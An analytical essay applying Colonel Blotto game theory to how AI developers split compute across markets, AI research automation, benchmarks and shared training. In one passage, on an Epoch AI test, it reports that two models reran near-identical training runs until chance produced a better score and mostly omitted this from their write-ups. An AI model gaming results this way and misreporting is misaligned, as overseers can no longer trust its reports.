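Total aggregation fits if customers in each market pay for a separate product, as when a film studio buys video generation and a software company buys a coding agent. Leading in one market must also not change the value of leading in another, and the developer must aim to maximize total expected revenue, whichever markets it comes from.

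In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give some support to the first premise by pointing out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, profit from video would count the same as profit from coding.

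The second premise is the doubtful one, because many customers buy a single subscription and use it for letters, spreadsheets, pictures and code. A developer that falls behind in one of these can lose the whole subscription, which makes its leads in the others less valuable.

Where the premises hold, a developer with less computing power should follow the earlier advice for total aggregation. It should spread its resources across lottery fronts, keep its allocation unpredictable on decisive ones, and specialise permanently only if it has a reason that its rivals don't share.

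### One front that delivers the others

The best-known best-shot argument about AI is narrower than the general rule because it applies to only one front, the automation of AI research. People don't expect a lead in voice, for example, to produce a lead in robotics. Under this argument, nearly all the value lies on that one front, as in a version of Gross and Wagner's game where one hill is worth more than all the others combined.

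This makes a large difference to the weaker side. In the running example, a weaker developer that needs to win any one of five lottery fronts succeeds 90% of the time. If it needs to win AI research in particular, and both sides spend all their resources on it, its chance is 37.5%, or zero if that front is decisive rather than a lottery.

The argument has three premises: AI systems can take over AI research, the developer that leads in automating that research will improve faster at everything else, and its rivals can't catch up before it secures the other markets.

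Developers take the first premise seriously. Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Anthropic is more guarded in *When AI builds itself*, which describes this kind of self-improvement as neither here yet nor inevitable, though possibly closer than most institutions are prepared for.

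In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of the first premise, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Correcting for how much it slowed training reduced this to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

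Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mostly left this out. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have scored far worse a year earlier. The test covers only one invention, so it is good evidence that full automation hadn't arrived by October and weak evidence about 2028.

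Agents do much better on other parts of the work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Anthropic's alignment researchers found that automated research is already practical on problems whose results a computer can grade. They concluded that the main remaining bottleneck is designing the right measures for the agents to improve.

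This unevenness is the main objection to the second premise. If AI research needs many kinds of work, a developer can automate most of them and still be held up by the rest. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. But a developer only needs to be faster than its rivals to win a race, so a modest speed-up that they lack might be enough even if some bottlenecks remain.

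Whether it is enough depends on the third premise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this premise in a formal model. Labs start with an AI model that automates machine learning engineering and race towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. At any given capability, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and the final AI model makes research ten times as fast as the first. A lab that uses half its compute for research finishes in 18 months. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

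The model can be applied to the running example. At the start, the stronger developer has 50 units for research and the weaker one has 30, and both totals then double every six months. A developer that starts with $x$ units for research finishes after $T$ months, where

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \left(2^{1.5}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{50}{x}}$$

The weaker developer finishes after 21 months, three months behind the stronger one. Progress accelerates so sharply that the weaker developer is only about halfway along Gan's capability scale when the stronger one reaches the end. If the leader can secure the other markets in those three months, winning one front does win the others. If customers and regulators move more slowly than that, the follower will have an equally capable model while most of the markets are still open.

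The weaker developer could win by concentrating on research, but only if its rival doesn't do the same. If it stops serving customers and starts with 57 of its 60 units in research and 3 in safety, it finishes in about 17 months, ahead of a rival that still uses half its compute for research. If the rival also concentrates, the rival can finish in less than 15 months. Gan also assumes that a lab's computing power grows however little it sells, and a developer that pays for its chips out of revenue couldn't rely on that growth.

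Even in this model, the leading developer doesn't always win the front. With the sensitivity Gan fits, a developer three months behind a single rival would still have a 44% chance of the prize. He chose that sensitivity to make racing labs put half their compute into research, so it isn't a measurement. Serving customers adds nothing to the model's final payoff, so Gan is assuming the one-front rule and working out its consequences.

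A developer that is unsure which rule applies can adjust the fronts' values to reflect its doubt. Suppose that AI research is one of five equal lottery fronts, and that both developers see a 30% chance that it will decide everything and a 70% chance that the fronts simply add up. AI research then accounts for 30% of the expected value plus a fifth of the other 70%, or 44%. By Friedman's rule, the weaker developer should put about 26 of its 60 units there and divide the rest equally among the other four fronts. It should abandon those fronts only if it is nearly certain that AI research will decide everything.

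Some investors seem much more confident than that. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (RSI), quotes an analyst who observed that the latest huge seed rounds went to start-ups focused on it. Betting on RSI is easier to defend for a new company with no other business to lose than for an established one.

### A general worker and its worst skill

Another argument is that customers want an agent that can do a whole job, which takes many skills, and that an agent lacking any one of them fails. A developer must therefore be good at everything, and some versions of the argument conclude that it must be the best at everything.

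Hendrycks and colleagues give the best-known statement of the middle step. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, a 2025 model, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, zero for storing long-term memories, and 57% overall. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and they warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a zero for memory storage lowers the total by only 10 percentage points.

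The disagreement is about how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the score with an exponent that controls this. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 30 on another, the ordinary average is 60. An exponent of −1 gives 45, and as the exponent falls further, the result approaches 30.

Economists use the same kind of formula for production. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, every task is a *weak link*, meaning that unlimited output from one task can't replace the others. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy, total output rises by the factor

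$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so automating it perfectly adds about 2% to output when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Perfect automation of a third of the economy adds 18% when $\sigma$ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, and 50% when it is 0.5. At 0.75, output more than triples. In their simulations, growth explodes only after the last weak links have gone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the dispute about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

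Weak links also change which skills are worth improving. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a job needs ten skills and an agent manages each one 90% of the time, it completes the job 35% of the time. Perfecting one skill raises this to only 39%. But if one of the ten works 10% of the time, bringing it up to 90% raises the agent's success from 4% to 35%. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model AI as carrying out runs of adjacent steps, and find that productivity rises non-linearly as AI improves. This is possibly because an agent that becomes usable at a middle step can join two runs, which removes the handovers between AI and a person on either side of that step.

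This doesn't show that a developer must beat its rivals at every skill. When production has a weak link, the standard depends on the job, and several developers can meet it at once. In a weakest-link contest, the standard on each front is the best rival's performance. In the running example with five lottery fronts, such a contest would have no winner about nine times in ten. Companies sell AI products even when rivals lead on some skills, so the contest version describes the market poorly.

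The production version has a weakness too, because developers can work around a missing skill. Hendrycks and colleagues describe models that use very long inputs in place of long-term memory and outside search tools in place of reliable recall. They consider these substitutes costly and brittle, and they don't treat their score as a direct predictor of automation. But customers may buy a brittle product if it is cheap and a person can step in when it fails.

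### Adequate everywhere and best somewhere

A developer might instead need a usable level of every skill and a lead in at least one. The first requirement is a fixed standard, and the second is a best-shot contest against rivals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) illustrates the first with a hypothetical system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Such a system could still be behind its rivals on all of them, and its developer would have to give customers another reason to choose it.

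The fixed standard takes a larger share of the smaller budget. Suppose that each of five skills needs at least 8 units to be usable. Meeting the standard takes 40 units from each developer, which leaves the weaker one 20 to allocate freely and the stronger one 60. The weaker developer's free budget is then one third of the stronger one's, although its total budget is 60% as large.

The weaker developer still has a good chance. If the fronts are decisive, it can put 28 units on one skill and 8 on each of the others. The stronger developer must also keep 8 units on every skill, so it can exceed 28 on at most two of them. If the weaker developer picks its skill at random and keeps the choice secret, it leads on that skill at least three times in five.

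The weaker developer can improve its chances by buying or licensing a skill it lacks. Suppose it licenses two skills for 3 units each instead of building them for 8. It can then put 38 units on one of the other three. The rival can probably see which skills the weaker developer has licensed, and so knows which three to guard, but if it builds everything itself, it can exceed 38 units on only one skill. The weaker developer therefore still leads at least two times in three.

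The advice is therefore to bring the worst necessary skill up to a usable level while spending as little as possible, buy whatever is for sale, and spend the rest on one front. The main risk is dependence on a supplier, which may be a rival that can raise the price or withdraw the licence. Some skills may also not be for sale. Hendrycks and colleagues think an add-on search tool can't substitute for a memory that learns from experience.

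### Leading on most things

Majority rule would apply if customers or investors compared developers on each front and gave most of their money to whoever led on more than half, with little regard for the size of the lead. A large company that wants one supplier for all its departments might choose roughly this way, with each department favouring the developer that is best at that department's work.

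There is little direct evidence that buyers do this. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it led with one coding benchmark, on which the model scored 88.8 and its predecessor 88.0 (Buntz 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). A developer that thought its customers counted leads would be more likely to advertise the count. The rule also requires the developer's payoff to jump at the halfway point. If buyers instead weigh each strength by its usefulness, there is no such jump and total aggregation applies.

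If majority rule did apply and the fronts were lotteries, a weaker developer should contest all of them rather than only enough for a bare majority. If the fronts were decisive and its budget were too small to win a majority, it would do better to seek customers who choose suppliers by a different rule, or to persuade buyers to count different fronts.

### Observations that would separate the rules

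| Rule | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Total aggregation | Specialists earn steadily in one market while trailing in the rest | Customers drop a developer's coding product because its video product is poor |
| One front delivers the others | The leader in automated research pulls ahead on one front after another | Developers automate most of their research and the order on other fronts hardly changes |
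| Weakest-link contest | Customers leave as soon as a rival is better at any one skill | A developer prospers while rivals lead on several skills |
| Adequate everywhere, best somewhere | Sales jump when the worst skill becomes usable, and improving it further adds little | Agents sell well as complete workers despite lacking a necessary skill |
| Majority | Orders or investment jump when a developer takes its third lead out of five | Income rises with each lead, with no jump at half |

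Some of these observations will be hard to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure, so outsiders may not know who leads on that front. Outsiders can learn more from developers with uneven records, because a developer that leads on nearly everything would succeed under every rule.

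Rivals may also face different rules at the same time. A company that sells a general office assistant has to worry about its worst skill, while one that sells only video tools mainly has to consider the video market. Total aggregation, with a minimum standard for general agents, seems the most plausible description of sales in 2026. The one-front argument is a forecast about the next few years, and a developer can let it influence its budget before it is proven.

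## Shared training and budgets that can grow

In the classic Colonel Blotto game, a unit spent on one front does nothing on the others, and an unspent unit is worth nothing. Neither assumption fits AI developers well. A developer usually builds its coding, mathematics and office products on the same general model, so much of its training helps all of them. It can also raise more money, save what it doesn't need, or rent out spare chips.

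### An investment that lifts every front

Kovenock and Roberson use the term *infrastructure investment* for spending that adds the same strength on every front at once. One of their examples is a military command centre, which costs the same whether it serves one front or all of them. They trace this kind of model to 2001 work by Lizzeri and Persico, in which a political party can promise money to particular voters or offer a public good to everyone.

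The closest equivalent in AI is general pretraining, though Kovenock and Roberson don't make this comparison. Developers first train a model on a huge, varied collection of data, then train it for particular kinds of work.

An example with five decisive fronts, each worth 60 to both developers, illustrates the survey's theorem on infrastructure. Neither developer has a fixed budget, and each pays 1 for every unit it uses. One developer can also pay 50 for an investment that adds 20 units of strength on every front. Buying the same strength front by front would cost 100.

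If nobody could make the investment, competition would eliminate all profit. Each developer would spend 150 on average and win fronts worth 150. If one developer makes the investment, it earns 50 on average and the rival still earns nothing. This profit equals what the developer saves by not buying the strength separately for each front.

In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson describe, each developer has the same strength on all five fronts and chooses the level at random:

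| Strength on every front | Owner's probability | Rival's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | – | 1/6 |
| Random, between 0 and 10 | 1/6, without investing | 1/6 |
| Exactly 20 | 1/6, with the investment alone | – |
| Random, between 20 and 60 | 2/3, with the investment and extra units | 2/3 |

Neither side chooses a level between 10 and 20. The owner would have to spend at least 50 on ordinary units to reach 10 on every front, and for the same 50 it can have 20 on every front. The rival gains nothing by going from 10 to 15, because the owner never chooses a level between them. The rival can't make a profit at any level, since $x$ units on a front beat the owner with probability at most $x/60$ and so win at most $x$ on average, which is no more than they cost.

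Each side's strength is the same on all five fronts, so one side wins them all. The owner does so 54% of the time. Most of its profit comes from spending less, as its average spending falls from 150 to 112.5.

The profit also depends on the rival being unable to make the same investment. If both developers could invest on the same terms, a similar calculation gives each an expected profit of zero. All the leading developers pretrain general models, so the theorem fits a cheaper training method that rivals lack better than it fits pretraining.

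### Shared training with unequal budgets

As of their 2010 survey, Kovenock and Roberson knew of no formal study of infrastructure on lottery fronts. Some simple cases can be worked out for the running example of 100 units against 60. Suppose that one unit of general training adds 0.4 of a unit to each of five equally valuable fronts, twice the total that a unit of targeted spending adds. The table compares three versions of this case with a baseline of no general training.

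| General training available | Stronger side's strength per front | Weaker side's strength per front | Weaker side's chance on each front |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 37.5% |
| Any amount | 40 | 24 | 37.5% |
| One size: 50 units for a lift of 20 | 30 | 22 | 42% |
| One size: 80 units for a lift of 32 | 36 | 12 | 25% |

If developers can buy any amount of general training, both spend their whole budgets on it and the weaker one's odds don't change. If it comes in only one size and both can afford it, the weaker developer benefits, because both gain equally from the training and the stronger one has to spend its remaining 50 units at the ordinary price. If only the stronger developer can afford it, the weaker one is much worse off. Shared training therefore narrows the gap between developers if its returns run out early, and widens it if a competitive training run costs more than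 the weaker one has.

General training also makes it less important to divide the budget correctly. Suppose again that developers can buy any amount of general training at half price, but that coding holds 60% of the total value and the other four fronts hold 10% each. Friedman's rule would put 60% of each budget into coding. With general training available, both developers should instead spend two thirds of their budgets on it and one third on coding specifically. If coding held less than 40% of the value, they should spend nothing on coding specifically.

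### When work on one front helps another

Pretraining improves performance on every front, but work on a single front can also help nearby ones. Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2024), in *Interconnected Conflict*, study contests in which some of the effort on each front spills over to others, as when advertising in one medium makes people notice it in another. In their model, each front is a lottery or noisier than a lottery, the two contestants pay for each unit of effort, and the spillovers are the same for both contestants.

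They find that the pattern of spillovers affects only where each side spends, not its payoff, total spending or chance of winning any front. Both sides spend more on fronts that help many others, and the fronts that get no direct spending are the same for both.

The same reasoning applies to fixed budgets on lottery fronts. Suppose each unit spent on coding adds a tenth of a unit to each of the other four fronts. The weaker developer in the running example should then put 20 units on coding and 10 on each of the others, instead of 12 on every front. The stronger one should divide its budget in the same proportions, so the weaker one's chance stays at 37.5% on every front. If each unit spent on coding adds at least a fifth of a unit to each of the others, both developers should spend everything on coding.

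This would look like specialisation, although both developers would still be competing on all five fronts. Spillovers improve a developer's odds only if it gains more from them than its rival does, for example because its coding and mathematics teams share methods better.

### When combinations of fronts have value

Prizes may also link fronts. In a 2009 game by Golman and Page, which Kovenock and Roberson summarise, players compete for pairs of fronts as well as single fronts. A player wins a pair if the product of what it puts on the two fronts is larger than its rival's. A possible AI equivalent is an agent that has to read a screen and write code, since good coding is of little use if the agent can't read the screen.

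Five fronts form ten pairs, so there are fifteen contests, counting the fronts themselves. Leaving a front empty hurts a developer more than in the classic game, because the amounts on the two fronts in a pair are multiplied, and an empty front gives zero for every pair that includes it. A developer that leaves two fronts empty loses seven of the ten pairs to a rival that puts something on every front. In the single play shown earlier, the weaker developer put 25 units on coding, 5 on video and 30 on robotics, and won two of the five fronts. If pairs had also counted, it would have won two of the ten pairs, for a total of four of the fifteen contests.

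Counting pairs of fronts isn't enough to make a fixed plan safe. If budgets are equal and one player divides its units evenly across five fronts, the other can abandon one front and spread its units over the remaining four, winning all four and the six pairs among them. Golman and Page showed that a fixed plan can be an equilibrium if every combination counts, from single fronts up to all five.

For equal budgets, the reason is that an even split gives the largest possible product over all five fronts. A rival with a larger product on, say, coding and video must have a smaller one on the other three, so it can win at most one of those two contests. Thirty of the 31 combinations form 15 such pairs, and the even split wins the remaining one, all five fronts together. The rival therefore wins at most 15 of the 31.

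This gives AI developers a reason not to leave fronts empty when customers want skills used together, though the requirement is milder than in a weakest-link contest.

### What benchmark scores show

How far these game-theoretic models apply depends on how separate the fronts in AI are. One source of evidence is benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their AI models. If coding and mathematics were unrelated, an AI model's rank in one would be a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

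Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median drops surprisingly little between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), and benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

These figures probably exaggerate how closely the fronts are linked. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and some benchmarks cover models released many years apart, when a 2025 model will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. A developer deciding how to divide its chips needs to know how it compares with its current rivals, and a correlation that comes mostly from old models losing to new ones is of little use for that comparison.

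Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' scores on many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first of these sums, or components, accounts for about half the variation. Its main weights are all positive and similar in size, so it works as a measure of general capability.

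The second component is much weaker and barely distinguishable from noise. Models score highly on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. The newest of those five OpenAI models is GPT-5, from 2025, so later models may show a different pattern.

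*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast by giving each model a single capability number and checking where that number predicted benchmark scores badly. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

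### Two explanations for the general component

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component accounts for so much. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities that each need separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay for all the work.

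How well a Blotto model fits depends on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, nearly all spending is infrastructure and developers have little to divide among fronts. If the contingent one is right, developers are playing something close to the classic game, and the scores are correlated because every large developer funds every front.

Benchmark scores can't settle this, since they would look roughly the same in either case. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if general training were enough. But they might buy it even if training in one area also helps in many others.

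A benchmark for an unusual skill would be a better test if developers had never trained their top models for it. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them, which would bias the selection of benchmarks.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

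Experiments can separate the two explanations better than scores, because researchers can train a model on one subject and see how its performance on the others changes. Several 2026 papers did this, most of them using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small open model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it trained on, although mathematics data worked best. Science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles hardly improved without their own data. Mathematics may have improved in every case because the model had already learned a lot of it in pretraining, and any practice at reasoning was enough to bring it out.

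Training on mathematics also seems to help coding more than the reverse. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematical answers made them better at choosing between programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. In *ROSS* (2026), further training on mathematics raised every score measured in coding and instruction following. Further training on code left scores outside coding about the same overall: the score on one mathematics competition fell by 1.8 points, and the scores on two others rose by 1.6 and 2.7.

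If this pattern holds for the largest models, mathematics is a front with spillovers in Dziubiński and colleagues' sense. Developers should then spend more on it than the market for mathematical products would justify, because some of that spending also counts towards coding.

Other results give less support to the deep explanation. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models fine-tuned on either mathematics or code failed to generalise to the other. Some of the paper's models had no earlier language training, so they lacked the general foundation that might connect the two subjects.

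*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics but had mixed effects elsewhere. When two models from different families were trained on identical data, one improved while the other got worse on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding coding data improved coding but not performance in general. A developer therefore can't assume that training for one front will help on the others, or even that it won't hurt performance there.

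These experiments used open models much smaller than the leading ones, and transfer may grow with scale. They suggest an answer between the two explanations, in which pretraining behaves much like infrastructure and later training is more like ordinary spending on a front, though with some uneven spillovers. If so, the classic game describes how developers divide their later training budget better than how they divide all their computing power.

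### When unspent money keeps its value

Kvasov (2007), in *Contests with limited resources*, studied simultaneous contests between two players with limited budgets who keep whatever they don't spend. He named research and development races as an example. He solved the case of equal budgets, and Roberson and Kvasov (2012), in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, extended the analysis to unequal budgets.

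If the budgets aren't too unequal, each side plays the classic game with the amount it chooses to spend in place of its full budget. Kovenock and Roberson give formulas for these amounts. With $n$ decisive fronts worth $v$ each, the weaker side spends its whole budget $B_B$ or $nv/2$, whichever is smaller. The stronger side spends

$$\min\left\{B_A,\; \frac{nv}{2},\; \sqrt{\frac{nv\,B_B}{2}}\right\}$$

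Suppose the budgets are 100 and 60 and each of five fronts is worth 60. The last term is then $\sqrt{150 \times 60}$, about 94.9. The stronger developer spends that much and keeps 5.1, while the weaker one spends all 60.

The stronger developer cuts back because keeping an extra unit is worth 1, while using it is worth only 0.9. In the classic game with these budgets, that unit would win it 0.015 of a front. As the developer spends less, its remaining units become more valuable, and when it spends 94.9 units, the last one is worth exactly 1. Each of the weaker developer's units wins it more than 1.5, so it has no reason to save any.

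Holding back makes a bigger difference on lottery fronts. By the corresponding formula in Kovenock and Roberson, the stronger developer spends only about 74 of its 100 units there, while the weaker one still spends all 60. This raises the weaker developer's chance of winning each front from 37.5% to about 45%, whereas on decisive fronts its expected share rises from 30% to 31.6%.

The formulas do not apply on decisive fronts when the weaker side's spending is no more than $2/n$ of the stronger side's. Roberson and Kvasov found that the game is then no longer closely connected to the classic one, and they constructed a different equilibrium.

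### Raising capital and renting out chips

The same formulas show what happens when a developer raises more money. In the table, there are still five decisive fronts worth 60 each, and each unit raised costs the developer 1 if spent. Profit is the expected value of the fronts won minus the units spent.

| Budgets of A and B | Spending of A and B | Profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 94.9 and 60 | 110.3 and 34.9 |
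| 1,000 and 60 | 94.9 and 60 | 110.3 and 34.9 |
| 100 and 66 | 99.5 and 66 | 101.0 and 33.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 and 122.5 | 22.5 and 55.1 |
| 200 and 200 | 150 and 150 | 0 and 0 |

A's extra 900 units in the second row make no difference, because A already had more than it wanted to spend. B is slightly worse off after raising 6 units, since A responds by spending 4.6 more. B would prefer to raise the money and leave it unspent, but A knows that B will want to spend it. Raising a larger sum does help B, because A runs out of money to respond with. If both can raise as much as they like, they compete away the whole profit.

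That last result depends on decisive fronts. On lottery fronts, two developers with ample money would each spend 75 and make a profit of 75. Easy access to capital therefore hurts profits much less when luck plays a large part.

Renting out chips works like keeping money, except that the value of an unused chip depends on the rental market. In *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, Kaźmierowski (2025) proves that a Blotto game with costs is equivalent to a game with fixed budgets and one additional front, which holds the resources that a player doesn't use. A developer's rental business would be that additional front.

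The proof adds each player's costs to its rival's payoff. This makes the game constant-sum. It doesn't change either player's best plan, because neither can affect what the other spends. A computer can then solve the game quickly with existing methods for fixed budgets, even if costs differ between fronts or rise with the amount bought. In Kaźmierowski's tests, a game with 30 fronts and 50 units per side took 15 to 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

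Suppose the rent for a chip in the example doubles, so each unused unit earns 2. The stronger developer then uses about 67 units and rents out 33, while the weaker one still uses all 60. High rents therefore narrow the gap between the number of units each developer uses, even if the tenants are companies outside the contest. If the tenant is a rival, that rival's budget grows as well.

A developer can keep unspent money for next year, but an hour of computing power is lost if nobody uses it. Raising money also doesn't immediately provide more chips, since data centres take time to build. A developer that can't easily rent out its chips therefore faces something close to the classic game over a single quarter, but not over several years.

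Even then, the stronger developer in the example leaves part of its budget unspent only if each front is worth less than about 67. Companies that expect the leading positions in AI to be worth far more than their current budgets would spend their entire budgets.

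## More than two rivals, visible moves and alliances

When two contestants place the same values on the fronts, whatever one loses the other gains. If a third joins, a contestant can also gain when its rivals direct their resources against each other. The AI industry has at least five large developers, and they can watch one another's releases, hiring and chip purchases before deciding what to do next.

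### Three or more equal developers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues solved the game on decisive fronts for three players with equal budgets, provided that no front holds more than a third of the total value. For more than three players with equal budgets, their solution requires that the fronts can be divided into groups of equal value, one per player. With five developers, it therefore covers ten fronts of equal value but not eleven.

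Suppose that three developers have 100 units each and compete on five equal fronts. In equilibrium, each one's spending on a front lies between 0 and 60, and the chance that it is no more than $x$ is $\sqrt{x/60}$. The average is still 20, but extra rivals make the amounts more uneven:

| Developers with 100 units each | Most that one puts on a front | Median on a front | Chance of putting less than 5 on a front |
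|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 29% |
| 5 | 100 | 6.3 | 47% |

This happens because a developer has to beat the highest of its rivals' allocations on a front. With $x$ units there, it beats each of two rivals with probability $\sqrt{x/60}$, and so beats both with probability $x/60$. Each unit therefore adds 1/60 to the expected number of fronts won, whichever front it is placed on, and 100 units win 1.67 fronts on average, an equal share.

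If the two rivals instead kept to the two-player plan and drew uniformly between 0 and 40, the chance of beating both by putting $x$ on a front would be $(x/40)^2$. Putting 20 on every front would win 1.25 fronts on average, while putting 40 on each of two and 20 on a third would win 2.25. Adding a third rival therefore makes it better to concentrate spending, until everyone's spending is uneven enough to cancel the gain.

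With three developers and three equal fronts, a developer can draw such an allocation by picking a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius one and squaring its three coordinates. The squares add up to one, so they can serve as shares of the budget. Boix-Adserà and colleagues handle more fronts by rotating the sphere in a space with one dimension for each front.

The game with four or more equal players is still unsolved when the fronts can't be sorted into equal groups, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues list no solution for more than two players with unequal budgets. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) replaces the separate fronts with a continuous territory but keeps the budgets equal. AI developers' budgets are far from equal, so these solutions are useful for understanding how crowding works but not for deciding what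 any company should spend.

### Staying on a crowded front

Unequal budgets are easier to analyze on lottery fronts. If all developers agree on the fronts' values, it is still an equilibrium for each to divide its budget in proportion to those values, however many developers there are. How crowded each front is matters when some rivals compete on only a few fronts.

In the running example, two developers split 100 and 60 units across five equal lottery fronts. If a specialist arrives with 30 units and puts them all into coding, the weaker of the two original developers cuts its coding budget from 12 units to about 4 in the new equilibrium, and the stronger one cuts its own from 20 to about 19.

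They react differently because, for a given amount of its own spending on a front, a developer gains most from the next unit when its rivals' combined spending there is about the same as its own. The weaker developer was already behind in coding, with 12 units against 20, and the specialist puts it further behind, at 12 against 50. The stronger one goes from well ahead, at 20 against 12, to behind, at 20 against 42. If nobody reacted, the specialist would reduce the return on the weaker developer's next coding unit by a third, but the return on the stronger one's by only 7%. So a third rival gives a small developer much more reason than a large one to leave a crowded front.

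The number of players needed before one enters a less valuable front depends on how much that front is worth. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study a version in which players only decide whether to enter each front. The entrants share its value equally, and if nobody enters, all the players share it. In one example, each player can enter one of two fronts. If the small front is worth a quarter of the large one, nobody enters it until there are six players. Companies normally earn nothing from a market that none of them enters, and in that case five would be enough, because a fifth of the large market is worth less than the whole of the small one.

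### Fronts fought in sequence

Developers compete on different fronts at different times, and each can see who won the last one. An early win can change how hard both sides fight later. Klumpp and Polborn studied this in American primary elections. They cite figures for 1980, when George Bush and Ronald Reagan put about three quarters of their campaign budgets into states that voted before the end of March, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates.

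The result for a best-of-three on lottery fronts, with a prize of 100 and freely chosen spending, is found by working backwards from the third front. If two equal developers reach that front with one win each, winning it is worth 100 to either of them. Each spends 25 and wins half the time, so each expects a profit of 25 from that point on.

On the second front, the leader gets 100 if it wins and a third front worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because a win would merely take it to the third front. On a lottery front, a side with $V$ at stake against a rival with $W$ spends

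$$\frac{V^2W}{(V+W)^2}$$

so the leader spends three times as much as the laggard and wins the second front three times in four.

| Front | At stake for the leader | At stake for the laggard | Leader spends | Laggard spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (level) | 65.6 | 65.6 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Second | 75 | 25 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Third, if level | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The 65.6 in the first row is the value of being the leader at that point (67.2) minus the value of being the laggard (1.6). A developer that loses the first front cuts its spending by more than two thirds, although it is no less capable than before.

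*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) found that the loser of the first front in a best-of-three contest gives up if only the overall prize matters and both sides value it equally. A deciding third front would be so fiercely contested that neither side could expect a net gain from it. The laggard therefore gains nothing by winning the second front, and the leader wins the remaining fronts unopposed.

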